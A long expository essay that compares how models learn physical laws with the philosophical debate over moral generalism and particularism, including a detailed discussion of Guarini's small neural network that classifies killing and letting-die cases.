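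Video generators trained on real footage have trouble even with ordinary gravity. In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) found that most generators show objects falling as slowly as they would on the Moon or Mars, and show two balls dropped from different heights accelerating at different rates. Fine-tuning one model on only 100 examples corrected both faults. That is encouraging, but it was possible because the researchers knew the correct value for gravitational acceleration.

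Later work also complicates the idea that these models copy the nearest case. *PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tested whether three open video generators could produce requested physical values, such as the gravity of the Moon or Jupiter. In two of the three, the request had little effect, and the value depended instead on the random seed, the number that sets the noise a video starts from. One seed consistently gave one wrong gravity, and another seed gave a different one. Neither copying the nearest familiar value nor falling back on a single default could explain this pattern. The results may have been worse because the test scenes were simple drawings, quite unlike the footage these models learn from.

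Current models do only moderately well on everyday physics. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured 1,280 videos from eight generators on 40 tasks. One task shows two pendulums of equal length but different weights, which should swing in step. The best model scored 57.76 out of 100, although many videos looked smooth and convincing.

### Language models in worlds with altered physics

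Large language models can approach physics in another way, because they are trained on physics textbooks and, as agents, can run experiments and write down a law as a formula. To prevent them from recalling known laws, researchers put them in simulated worlds with different physics.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 such worlds, some with hidden particles or forces that change over time. An agent places test particles, watches how they move, and submits an explanation and a program that predicts the motion. It passes a world only if both are good. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% within five attempts. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed fewer worlds. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to settle on a law early and adjust its numbers instead of reconsidering it.

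Newer models are better at finding hidden laws, but accurate prediction remains a poor sign that they have found the right one. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 118 problems from scientific research. In one part, each model queried a simulator to discover a modified version of a published formula. GPT-6 scored 72 out of 100 for recovering the formula's structure, compared with 58 for GPT-5.5. In another part, models proposed formulas for real data. When two models' formulas differed in accuracy, the more accurate one was also more scientifically valid in only 54% of comparisons, counting ties in validity as half. On a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

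In both studies the agents knew they were looking for a law, but a model in an unfamiliar situation may first have to notice that its usual assumptions no longer hold. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) tested this by letting 12 models explore simulated rooms without a task or any hint that the physics was unusual. GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law in 16.7% of its runs, and in 28.6% when the researchers told it what to look for and gave it a clue. The other 11 models scored zero, partly because the standard was strict. Claude Opus 5, for example, named the correct law in 16.7% of its runs, but its experiments never adequately supported its reports.

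In one room, a hidden force drove a red ball north, and pushing any object briefly switched the force off. GPT-6 Astra observed the red ball start moving again by itself, dropped its planned test and inferred the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash observed a similar restart but continued with its original plan.

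## Do right actions share a pattern that a learner could find?

In the simulated worlds of the last section, the researchers had written the physical laws themselves, so there was a pattern for the models to find. Philosophers disagree about whether morality contains anything comparable. Moral generalists think morality is best understood through principles, while moral particularists think that morality, or at least sound moral judgment, does not depend on them. If the generalists are right, a learner might find the principles behind its examples and apply them to unfamiliar cases, but if the particularists are right, it may need some other way to judge those cases correctly.

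### One principle, several or none

Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, compares traditional moral theory to the search in physics for a single theory of all the fundamental forces. Utilitarianism is the simplest candidate for such a theory of morality. In the version Berker describes, the pleasure an act causes always counts for it and the pain always counts against it, in proportion to the amount. The right act is the one with the highest total of pleasure minus pain. A learner that found this rule could apply it to any act whose effects on pleasure and pain it could predict.

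The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought that no single principle could explain which actions are right. In 1930 he listed seven basic kinds of duty, including duties to keep promises and to help others. He called them "prima facie" duties because each always counts in favor of an act, but other duties can outweigh it. He also thought that the weight of each duty depends on the circumstances, and that no general rule determines it. So a learner could find out from examples that having made a promise counts in favor of keeping it, but would still need judgment to decide how much it counts in a new case.

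Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, give an example in which a verdict changes twice. We learn that someone broke a promise, and we judge the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and we judge it right. Finally, we learn that many more people died as a result, and we judge it wrong again.

Fixed weights are enough to produce these changes. Suppose a broken promise counts −1, a life saved +10 and a life lost −10. Breaking the promise totals −1 on its own, 9 if it saves a life, and −21 if three people also die. The verdict goes from wrong to right and back to wrong, while the broken promise counts −1 in every case.

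Particularists go further than Ross. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes particularists who deny that there are any moral principles, those who say only that we lack good reason to believe in them, and those who advise people not to use them. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, came to hold that moral thought does not depend on a suitable supply of principles, even if some exist. This more cautious view allows that a learner could find a principle that fits.

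### Reasons that change sides

The main argument for particularism starts from holism about reasons, the thesis that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. The essay *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* describes one of Dancy's cases. Someone who has borrowed a book normally has a reason to return it, but if she learns that the lender had stolen it, returning it to him would be wrong.

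In the promise example, breaking the promise still counted against the act, even though saving the life outweighed it. Here, particularists say, the reason to return the book to the lender no longer exists, so there is nothing to outweigh.

Dancy's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, gives an example of a reason that reverses. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But suppose a drug has swapped red and blue in your vision. The thing's red appearance is then a reason to believe it is blue. Reasons for action can reverse too. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but if the law interferes in private life, it can be a reason to do it as a protest. Dancy thinks it would be strange if moral reasons had a different logic from all other reasons.

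Holism concerns what each feature contributes. Particularists also deny that adding up the contributions always gives the overall verdict. Berker reads them as believing that no finite formula of any kind would give the verdict.

Holism may have exceptions. According to Berker, Dancy has conceded that a "privileged few" reasons may count the same way in every context, probably including the deliberate infliction of undeserved pain. A learner could safely extend these reasons from familiar cases to strange ones, provided it could recognize undeserved pain when it occurred.

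Some generalists reply that the examples describe the reasons incompletely. Väyrynen (2023), in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, gives the example of a promise to fix someone's bike. On this view, the full reason to fix it is that you made an informed, uncoerced promise to do something permissible, and that any other relevant conditions hold. A reason described this fully is much less likely to count for an act in one case and against it in another. Similarly, the full reason to return the book might be that it belongs to the lender, which was never true of the stolen one.

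For a learner, this amounts to changing the representation, like giving a network sin x instead of x. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the debate notes that if each reason is a large bundle of facts, the same reason may rarely occur twice. The learner would then have fewer examples of each reason to learn from.

### A model with one exception

A small formula shows what holism means for a learner. Let p be the amount of pleasure someone gets from an act. Let c be 1 if the pleasure is pleasure in cruelty, and 0 otherwise. The pleasure then contributes

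value = p(1 − 2c)

to the act. When c is 0, this is simply p. When c is 1, it is −p, so pleasure counts against the act. The formula leaves out the victim's suffering, because it covers only how the pleasure counts.

Now take a learner whose examples contain no cruelty. The simplest rule that fits them is value = p:

| Source of the pleasure | p | c | True value | Learner's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
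| Listening to a song | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Having dinner with friends | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Humiliating a stranger | 6 | 1 | −6 | 6 |
| Torturing a cat | 9 | 1 | −9 | 9 |

The learner gets the sign wrong in every case of cruelty. Its error is 2p, where p is the torturer's pleasure, so the error grows as that pleasure increases.

More measurements of small pendulum swings would help a learner, but more examples of harmless pleasure would not, because p and p(1 − 2c) are equal whenever c is 0. The gap ε in the limit that Aguilar and colleagues proved is then zero, so no method can guarantee better than a 50% chance of choosing correctly, however many examples it has. The learner's behavior in cases of cruelty depends entirely on its inductive bias.

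Even a little cruelty in the training data could greatly change what a learner can infer. If c ranges from 0 to 1, mild teasing might have a c of 0.05, which makes the value 0.9p. A learner that already assumed a formula of the right form could work out from this 10% reduction that full cruelty (c = 1) reverses the sign.

Assuming the wrong form causes a different error. Suppose a learner assumes that pleasure and cruelty each make a fixed contribution, and its examples are pleasures of 1, 2 and 3, each with and without cruelty. The additive rule with the smallest squared error gives every harmless act a value of 2 and every cruel act a value of −2. The signs are all correct, but the rule ignores the amount of pleasure, so it gives a harmless pleasure of 10 a value of 2. No additive rule fits these examples better, because more pleasure makes the harmless acts better and the cruel acts worse.

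The formula also shows that holism doesn't rule out principles. Pleasure counts for an action in some cases and against it in others, as holists say it can, yet one short rule covers all the cases.

### Exceptions inside the principle

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, two defenders of generalism, make the same point about real moral theories. They suggest, for example, that Kant thought happiness counts in favor of an act when pursuing it is consistent with the categorical imperative, his supreme principle, and otherwise gives no reason. If so, Kant believed that reasons vary with context and that a principle determines how.

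Dancy replies that if reasons can vary, it would be a "cosmic accident" if they happened to follow a principle. McKeever and Ridge answer that whether it would be an accident depends on what goodness is. If being good were the same as being non-malicious pleasure, for instance, it would be no accident that pleasure is good except when it is malicious.

The more difficult question is how many exceptions there are. On Väyrynen's sample principle, a promise is always a reason to act if it was informed and uncoerced, requires nothing impermissible, has not been canceled by the person who received it, and meets any further conditions that matter. The principle is complete only if the list of further conditions is finite.

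McKeever and Ridge argue that right actions must share a pattern, because people sometimes know what is right. To know that a promise gives you a reason to act, you have to be sensitive to anything that might cancel that reason. People can't reliably check for an unlimited number of such things. So if people with good judgment can get new cases right, there must be a finite number of features that matter, and they must work in regular ways.

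Critics object that people gain knowledge in other areas without relying on principles. Some also think McKeever and Ridge assume too much about how far practical wisdom reaches. They see moral judgment as a skill that works in a wide range of cases but may fail in completely new ones. This second objection is serious because the argument relies on wise people being right even about very unfamiliar cases, which nobody has established.

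Even a finite list of exceptions might not be learnable. A comedy roast, in which people mock someone who has agreed to it, might be an exception to the exception about cruelty. Suppose 20 such conditions, each present or absent, can affect how pleasure counts. If each condition always reverses the sign, regardless of the others, and the learner knows the rule has this form, it can identify the rule from 21 kinds of case: one with none of the conditions and one for each condition alone. If the effect of each combination is independent of the rest, the learner needs examples of all 1,048,576 combinations. Learnability therefore depends on whether the exceptions combine in a simple way, as well as on how many there are.

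Another generalist strategy is to use hedged principles, such as "all else equal, lying is wrong", which do not list their exceptions. Such a principle may mean only that lying is wrong except when it isn't. Väyrynen, who has defended hedged principles, describes a way to avoid this by looking for a deeper explanation.

His example is inequality of well-being, which may be bad because it is unfair or because it does not benefit everyone. If so, the same explanation predicts the exceptions. Inequality would not be bad in itself when some people have less because of their own choices, or when everyone is better off than they would otherwise be. A learner that had found the explanation could recognize an exception it had never seen, unlike one that had learned only that inequality is usually bad.

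Philosophers distinguish guides, which help people act well, from standards, which explain what makes acts right or wrong. The distinction resembles the one between Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force. Väyrynen notes that "killing is wrong" can be a highly reliable guide in our world even if some killings are permissible. It would be much less reliable in a lawless world where most killings were self-defense, whereas a standard would have to cover both worlds.

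### Gravity without a formula

Newton's law of gravitation (m₁m₂ / r², up to a constant) also multiplies its variables. The effect of adding a kilogram to one body depends on the mass of the other body and the distance between them. So learning isn't ruled out just because the effect of one feature depends on others. Even a change of sign can follow a law. Electrical force depends on the product of two charges, so a positive charge repels another positive charge and attracts a negative one. The cruelty formula works in much the same way, since 1 − 2c is 1 for harmless pleasure and −1 for cruel pleasure.

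Gravity is learnable because the law uses three variables in one fixed form. Like long addition, it also lets us break large problems into small ones. Berker points out that other nearby bodies don't change the force between two bodies, and that the total force on a body is the vector sum of the separate forces. Someone who knows the law for two bodies can therefore calculate the forces in a cluster of 50 bodies that nobody has observed.

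Berker then imagines a version of gravity that behaves as particularists think reasons do. The pull of one body on another changes with the positions and masses of all the other bodies, and may vanish or reverse. No general formula gives the separate pulls or combines them into a total. Someone who knew the forces in one arrangement of bodies therefore could not be sure of the forces in another.

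Berker argues that in such a world it is hard to see what a "separate force" could be. It is not the force that would act on a body if the others were absent, because that force might change when they were removed, and it is not a fixed contribution to the total, because no rule for combining forces gives it a fixed role. He thinks particularists have the same difficulty when they say that a reason "counts in favor" of an act, because their two claims about context leave it unclear what that means.

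This does not refute particularism, and Berker suggests that particularists might do better to state their view without talking about reasons. But if particularists are right, a learner could succeed only by judging each case as a whole, by some kind of resemblance to cases it had already seen. It could not learn separately what promises, pleasures and laws contribute and then combine those contributions to judge a new case.

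### A list of every case

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts supervenience, the claim that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral respect. There must therefore be a function that takes a complete non-moral description of an act and the world around it and returns the correct verdict. Such a function is much weaker than a principle, though, so its existence may not be enough for a learner.

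Suppose three yes-or-no facts completely describe each case. There are then eight kinds of case and 256 ways to label them right or wrong, all consistent with supervenience. Even if a learner knows the correct labels for seven kinds, supervenience doesn't make either label more likely for the eighth. With 30 facts, there are more than a billion kinds of case.

Real descriptions are much longer and include many irrelevant details, such as Väyrynen's example that an act took place east of Hollywood. The function may be just a vast list with one entry for every possible situation, each applying only to exact duplicates of that situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports general agreement that such functions are not moral principles, because they may include irrelevant information and do not explain why anything is right or wrong.

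Some particularists think no shorter description exists. According to the thesis of shapelessness, the acts a moral term applies to have nothing in common that can be stated in non-moral terms. The idea comes from John McDowell, who argued that however many examples we list, there may be no non-moral way to group just those examples. Margaret Little defends a similar view. She denies that exceptionless principles connect non-moral features to moral ones, although she and Mark Lance accept generalizations that hold under normal conditions, such as "lying is wrong".

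McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, compare moral categories with tin openers. Every tin opener is a physical object, but physics has no concept of purpose, so it provides no reason to group them together. Someone who knows what tin openers are for may recognize a new design at once, but a learner with only descriptions of shapes and materials would find this much harder.

Shapelessness can be a claim about meaning or about the acts themselves. Even if the meaning of "right" doesn't specify what right acts have in common, a learner could still discover something they share, as chemists discovered what samples of water share. Only the stronger claim, that right acts share nothing, would rule this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that thinking about moral concepts alone is unlikely to establish that claim.

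### Learning from finitely many cases

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that right acts must have something in common because people learn what "right" means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out a version of the argument, which in slightly different steps runs as follows:

1. Worlds that are identical in every non-moral respect are morally identical.
2. So there is a set of complete non-moral descriptions such that, whenever one of them is true, a given act is right.
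3. People learn the word "right" from a finite number of cases.
4. They can then apply it correctly to new cases.
5. They could not do this unless some pattern connected the cases they learned from to the new ones.
6. So a pattern unites the descriptions in the set, and a statement of that pattern would be a moral principle.

A particularist seems to have two ways to avoid this conclusion without denying that a pattern exists. López de Sa (2008), in *Defending “Restricted Particularism” from Jackson, Pettit & Smith*, explains why those three philosophers reject both. The first is to say that nobody could ever know the pattern, but then it wouldn't help someone learning the word. The second is to say that the pattern is knowable but that nobody could describe it in non-moral terms. Particularism would then be just G. E. Moore's older view that moral properties are their own kind of property.

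The strength of the argument depends largely on what "pattern" means. In a passage that López de Sa quotes, the three philosophers say they mean a commonality only in the weak sense of something that enables people to go on to new cases. On that reading, step 5 adds little to the no-free-lunch theorem. People must have an inductive bias that suits morality, but the pattern need not be short or resemble anything philosophers usually call a principle.

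Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends shapelessness against the argument, partly by discussing ordinary words such as "game". Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that games have no feature in common, only overlapping similarities. One game might share feature F₁ with a second, the second might share F₂ with a third, and the third might share F₃ with a fourth. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that all four still have something in common, namely that each has F₁ or F₂ or F₃.

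A list of features joined by "or" can describe known cases very well and still be useless for new ones. If a fifth game has F₄ but none of the listed features, the list wrongly excludes it, and adding "or F₄" afterwards only corrects the list for a game that has already been classified. To support step 5, the pattern would have to include the new game before anyone had classified it.

Tsu also borrows an objection from Jay Garfield. If people learn a concept by finding a common feature, that feature should be short and clear enough to learn, yet hardly anyone has tried to say what it is, even for "game". But people recognize ungrammatical sentences without being able to state the rules of grammar, so people's inability to state a pattern is poor evidence that nobody has learned one.

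Dancy's next reply uses the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on prototypes. People take longer to identify a penguin as a bird than to identify a robin as one. Rosch suggests this is because they learn the properties of typical birds, such as flying and having feathers, instead of one property that all birds share. Dancy suggests the same about moral concepts, and also appeals to neural networks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people can recognize an unusual right act because it has enough of the properties typical of right acts.

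Prototypes show that a concept does not need a feature common to every case, but they do not show that moral concepts lack a pattern in the weak sense, because "has enough of the typical properties" is itself a rule. If an act counted as right whenever it had at least three of five listed properties, a learner could find that rule even though two right acts might share only one property. Prototypes would be least reliable in cases unlike the typical ones, which is where the learner most needs help.

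Tsu adds an account based on defaults, which are generalizations that hold unless something defeats them. If we are told that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that Tweety flies, but we withdraw that conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Someone could understand moral terms by knowing what usually holds and what defeats it. A learner would have the same difficulty with defaults as with lists of exceptions. It can withdraw a conclusion only if it recognizes the defeater, and in the pleasure example it had never seen one.

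Tsu's most concrete counterexample is jade. People apply the word consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different structures and chemical compositions. Being "jadeite or nephrite" is too trivial to count as a shared nature. But the example supports shapelessness less than Tsu suggests, because a person can learn two minerals separately. If "jade" covered an unlimited number of unrelated minerals, it would be a mystery how anyone could classify a new one. The example is more worrying for extrapolation, because a learner that had seen only jadeite and judged by chemistry would reject nephrite.

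Tsu also questions what "similar" means. Jackson, Pettit and Smith say that people must justify different verdicts on similar cases. For instance, those who oppose contraception because it is unnatural have to explain why they don't oppose wearing spectacles. Tsu replies that jadeite and nephrite are similar on one measure and dissimilar on another, so the demand has little content until someone specifies the measure. He connects this with Kripke's puzzle about what it means to follow a rule.

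This is his strongest point, and it applies to machine learning too. A learner always generalizes from its examples by some measure of similarity. The video generators that matched objects by color before shape used a measure that was wrong for physics. The finite-learning argument shows that people who learn moral terms must share some suitable measure, but it doesn't show that this measure is a simple function of non-moral features or that a different kind of learner would have it.

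### A pattern in the people who judge

McDowell himself thinks people can extend moral terms because they share interests, feelings and a sense of what matters. Tsu illustrates this with an adult who puts on colorful clothes and dances for his aged parents. Someone brought up in Chinese culture would see this as an act of filial piety. A foreigner might watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common, and still not understand why anyone calls them pious.

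If that is right, there may be a pattern in how people respond to the acts they judge, rather than in the acts themselves. Jackson, Pettit and Smith call this view "restricted particularism" and suspect that many self-described particularists really hold it. López de Sa gives the example of David Lewis's theory that something is good if and only if we are disposed to value it under appropriately reflective conditions. Here, valuing something means wanting to want it, and "we" refers to the speaker and people relevantly like the speaker.

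Jackson, Pettit and Smith object that people who argue about morality compare the acts themselves, as in the argument about contraception and spectacles. López de Sa answers that people in a moral conversation presuppose that they are alike in what they would value. If they are alike in this way, similarities between acts matter to the argument even though the pattern is in people's responses to them.

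On this view, a learner could extend moral terms to new cases by predicting what people would value, just as it might recognize tin openers by working out what people use them for. Human judgments therefore matter much more here than in physics, where they are at best evidence about the planets. But ordinary judgments may not be the right ones to predict, because Lewis's condition concerns what people would value after reflection, and most training examples record what people say without reflecting. The drugged customer's report of delight is an extreme example.

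## Can a network learn right from wrong without principles?

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that nobody could learn the word "right" from a finite number of cases unless some pattern connected them. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, Dancy (1999) replies that people can learn moral concepts from examples even if the examples lack the kind of similarity that generalists believe in. He suggests that neural networks might show how. A network's engineer supplies a procedure for adjusting its weights, but no rule about which acts are right.

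In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, the philosopher Marcello Guarini (2013) divides the suggestion that a network can learn right from wrong without principles into two claims. The first is that networks can generalize from learned moral cases to new ones. The second is that they can do so without using general rules, principles or standards of any kind. Test cases can provide evidence for the first claim, but the second also depends on what happens inside the network.

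### Learned prototypes

The philosopher Paul Churchland had already described moral skill in terms of networks. In *Rules*, he illustrates this with an imaginary network that recognizes emotions in faces. An image of 4,096 points feeds into 80 middle units, which feed into five output units, one for each emotion. Each of the 327,680 connections between the image and the middle units strengthens or weakens a small part of the signal.

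The values of the 80 middle units place every face at a point in an 80-dimensional space. Training adjusts the connections until happy faces lie close together and far from angry ones. The center of the happy region is a prototype, and the network recognizes a new face as happy if its point is near that center. On Churchland's account, people learn to recognize cruelty or betrayal in much the same way, and they store what they learn as connection strengths in the brain instead of rules.

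Churchland also points out that lions hunt together and share the kill, though they have no language for stating rules. This is good evidence that cooperation doesn't require stated rules. But the lions' behavior could still follow a regularity that someone else could describe, just as planets follow the law of gravity without being able to state it.

The prototypes a learner forms depend on its examples. The psychologist Joshua Greene argues that good moral intuitions require both representative data and good training. He thinks people's intuitions are fairly reliable about everyday give-and-take within a group but unreliable about conflicts between groups, where training may reinforce each side's existing views.

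### The Moral Case Classifier

Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion with a small network, the Moral Case Classifier. It has 8 input units, 24 hidden units and 1 output unit, and it reads a case one phrase at a time. After each phrase, another 24 units copy the hidden units' values and feed them back in with the next phrase, so the beginning of a case can still affect the output at the end. The target output is 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

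In every case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. Guarini could add motives from a list of six and consequences from a list of eight. "Jill kills Jack to make money" is impermissible, and so is "Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge". If Jill kills Jack in self-defense and to defend the innocent, and this saves many innocent lives, the act is permissible.

If the motives and consequences could occur in any combination, there would be 65,536 possible cases. Guarini trained the network on 59 and tested it on 267 others. He gives no overall accuracy for the test cases in his discussion, but he reports the results for 66 in which the act frees someone from an imposed burden. The training set contained only four such killings, all impermissible, and four such cases of allowing to die, all permissible. The network classified all 33 new killings as impermissible and all 33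 new cases of allowing to die as permissible.

The training method made a large difference. In "straight training", the target output stayed at 0 until the network had read the whole case. In "subcase training", the network had to classify the case so far while phrases were still arriving. Some networks learned the task only by subcase training, and when both methods worked, subcase training was always faster.

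Subcases give the network information about intermediate stages, like the written steps in the long-addition experiments. If Jill kills Jack in self-defense and this saves many lives, the network can learn one verdict from the killing in self-defense alone and another from the complete case. This probably encourages it to learn how each phrase changes the verdict, so Guarini's method may partly explain what he found inside the network.

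The examples can also teach a network things that have nothing to do with morality. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes an earlier version that Guarini trained on 22 cases and tested on 38 more. It classified them relatively well, but it could become biased toward Jack or Jill if the training cases did not show both doing the same things.

### What each feature contributes

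To look inside the later network, Guarini treated the values of its 24 hidden units as coordinates, making each case a point in a 24-dimensional space. He then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the points vary most (the first principal component), then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on.

On the first principal component, all the permissible cases were on one side of zero and all the impermissible cases on the other. This isn't very surprising, because the output unit can only separate the two groups if the hidden units already represent them differently. The order of the cases along this line is more informative. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people generally moved a case toward the impermissible end, while self-defense, relief of extreme suffering and freedom from an imposed burden moved it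 toward the permissible end.

Guarini interprets this through "contributory standards". As a contributory standard, "killing is wrong" means only that killing counts against an act, and other features of the act can outweigh it. Ross's prima facie duties work the same way. If "killing is wrong" were a total standard, every killing would be wrong.

A strong contributory standard also fixes how much a feature counts, like the −1 for a broken promise in the earlier example. Guarini uses a weaker version, in which a feature always counts in the same direction but its weight can vary. For example, killing counts against an act in both a bank robbery and a defensive war. Planning might make the killing worse in the robbery, but less bad in the war if it keeps the killing within the laws of war.

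This is a middle position between fixed principles and full holism. Jeff Elman, the cognitive scientist who developed the type of network Guarini used, describes human behavior similarly in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*. He thinks most behavior lies somewhere between a list of stock responses and a set of rules that ignore context.

Guarini checked his interpretation by giving the network incomplete cases. Its training cases always included a motive or a consequence, but when he entered only "Jack kills Jill", the network classified it as impermissible. He then replaced the act with a code that was not in the training data, giving "Jill ___ Jack and freedom from imposed burden results", and the network classified this as permissible. So killing seems to push the output toward "impermissible" and freedom from a burden toward "permissible", with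 killing having the larger effect when both are present.

A holist could reply that features may count one way separately and another way together. In the most extreme version of this view, "killing to escape a burden" is a single whole whose parts contribute nothing of their own. Guarini's answer depends on how the network represents such cases.

### Opposite verdicts on similar cases

In 1971, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson asked readers to imagine waking up connected to a famous violinist. Kidnappers have attached you to him so that he can use your kidneys, and he will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson argued that pregnancy after rape is similar, since in both cases someone has used force to make one life depend on another, and that if you may disconnect yourself from the violinist, abortion after rape is also permissible.

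Some people accept the first verdict but reject the second, because they think disconnecting yourself only allows the violinist to die, while abortion kills. Guarini trained the network on labels that match this position, without endorsing it. He then examined a case in which Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, which also frees her from nine months in bed and an invasion of privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, but its hidden representation of the case was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, as measured by Mahalanobis distance.

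Guarini attributes this to the network weighting the features twice. The freedoms outweigh the killing in the connections from the input to the hidden units, but the killing outweighs the freedoms in the connections from the hidden units to the output. Only the features' weights change, not their directions. He argues that if "killing to escape a burden" were an indivisible whole, it would be hard to explain why this case is closer to the permissible cases than killing for money is.

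The same idea could explain why Thomson's argument changes some people's minds. They might judge the two cases differently but still sense that they are alike, and on reflection decide to treat them the same way. The network can't reconsider its judgments like this. Guarini calls the network "toy-like" and suggests that a separate reasoning system would have to use its representations to do so.

The evidence from distances is weaker than it may seem, partly because Mahalanobis distance depends on each group's spread. On a single scale, it is a case's distance from the group's average divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the permissible cases average 0 with a standard deviation of 4, and the impermissible cases average 10 with a standard deviation of 1. A case at 7 is nearer the impermissible average, but its Mahalanobis distance is 3 from the impermissible group and 1.75 from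 the permissible group, so it counts as closer to the permissible cases. Guarini accepts that another measure might give different results, but he thinks a holist would still have to explain similarity without separate contributions.

A simpler possible explanation is that the representation of Jill's case resembles those of permissible cases because they share several phrases, regardless of what those phrases contribute morally. Testing the same network before training would help show how much of the similarity came from learning moral verdicts.

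### A rule that nobody wrote down

Guarini has better evidence that features keep a constant direction than that their weights vary between cases. He infers a change in weight between two stages of the network's processing, not between cases. He says he has not yet done enough analysis to know whether some features strengthen or weaken others.

In fact, fixed weights are enough to reproduce the verdicts on the individual cases described above. Suppose killing counts −4, allowing to die 0, and a motive of money or revenge −2. Self-defense, defending the innocent and saving many lives count +2 each, and each kind of freedom counts +1. An act is permissible if the total is positive:

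| Case | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Jack kills Jill | −4 | Impermissible |
| Jill kills Jack to make money | −4 − 2 = −6 | Impermissible |
| Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge | 0 − 2 = −2 | Impermissible |
| Jill kills Jack in self-defense and to defend the innocent, saving many lives | −4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 2 | Permissible |
| Jill allows Jack to die and escapes an imposed burden | 0 + 1 = 1 | Permissible |
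| Jill kills Jack to escape a burden, nine months in bed and an invasion of privacy | −4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = −1 | Impermissible |

The network may not use these weights, and the weights might fail on other test cases. But they show that a network's verdicts can fit a simple principle that nobody supplied. Nanda and colleagues found that their clock network had learned to use trigonometric identities, though they hadn't given it any. So success on new cases supports Dancy's first claim but doesn't establish the second, that the network works without general principles.

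Other learning methods produce an explicit principle. Guarini's *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) mentions a machine-learning system by Anderson and Anderson that derived such a principle for a narrow area of medical ethics. The principle was "surveyable", Guarini's term for a standard short and simple enough for people to use in conscious reasoning.

A computer could use a principle far too long for a person to state. Guarini notes that the operating system Debian 4.0 had over 200 million lines of code, enough to fill about 1,000 encyclopedia volumes. He suggests that a network's moral space might contain strong general tendencies that we could describe mathematically, with exceptions that nobody could list in ordinary language. That would partly support both generalists and particularists, though he sees no reason to think it is true of his small network.

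A network may also learn patterns that no sensible moral principle would include. *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence* (Guarini and Benko, 2016) compares two networks that classify moral situations. In one, the order of the information could affect how the network processed it. That network had advantages in learning and handled noise better, so a developer might prefer it even though the order in which someone hears the facts shouldn't change what is right.

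Guarini also argues that killing always counts against an act in human moral reasoning. In one puzzle, a large man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, and the people inside can save themselves only by killing him. In a second version they only have to wound him gravely, and in a third they only have to ask him to make an effort. Morally, killing him seems much more like wounding him than like asking him. Guarini explains this by saying that the killing still counts against the act, even if saving everyone outweighs it.

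This is a good argument about killing, but it doesn't show that every moral feature behaves the same way. The harder cases for Guarini are features that seem to count for an act in some cases and against it in others. Pleasure, for example, usually counts in favor of an act, but pleasure in cruelty seems to count against it. A network with hidden units can learn such a reversal if its examples include it. But most people would expect the features Guarini describes, such as revenge and self-defense, to count the same way every time, so his experiment is not a strong test of holism.

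### New combinations of familiar phrases

Apart from the blank act, the test cases combined phrases from the network's training. The experiment resembles filling the gaps in the clock network's addition table more than adding longer numbers. It is still an achievement, because 59 cases are a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. But if the labels roughly follow an additive rule, the network had only about 16 contributions to learn: one for who acts, one for the kind of act, and one for each of the 14 motives and consequences.

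Guarini also decided in advance which facts were relevant. He recognizes this limit and illustrates it with two new cases, "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewey". The descriptions share no morally relevant words, but someone who understands autonomy can see that both acts violate it. A network that had never trained on cases involving autonomy couldn't apply the concept. Guarini suggests adding a second system to detect violations of autonomy and retraining the classifier on a few cases that mention them, but he calls this suggestion sketchy and too simple.

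The blank act was the only input from outside the training set, and it shows that the network could not judge a new kind of act. The eight numbers it received for the blank act contained no information about what Jill had done. If Guarini had used the same numbers to stand for "tortures" or "thanks", the network would have answered "permissible" both times.

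## What makes a moral answer correct in a case nobody has judged?

A network that calls torture permissible is plainly mistaken, because people have already judged torture, but it is harder to say what would make an answer mistaken in a case nobody has judged. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in 2026 that this problem is worse for values than for empirical concepts. People can test an empirical concept against the world and change or drop it if it predicts badly. Chemists dropped the idea of phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things gave off, after weighing showed that metals get heavier when they burn.

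Armstrong points out that an AI system might drop the concept of "human" or "money" in the same way, if it could predict events better by tracking atoms. Nobody would want it to drop humans from its values for that reason. Its values would still need some concept of a human, and no experiment can show whether the system has picked the right one.

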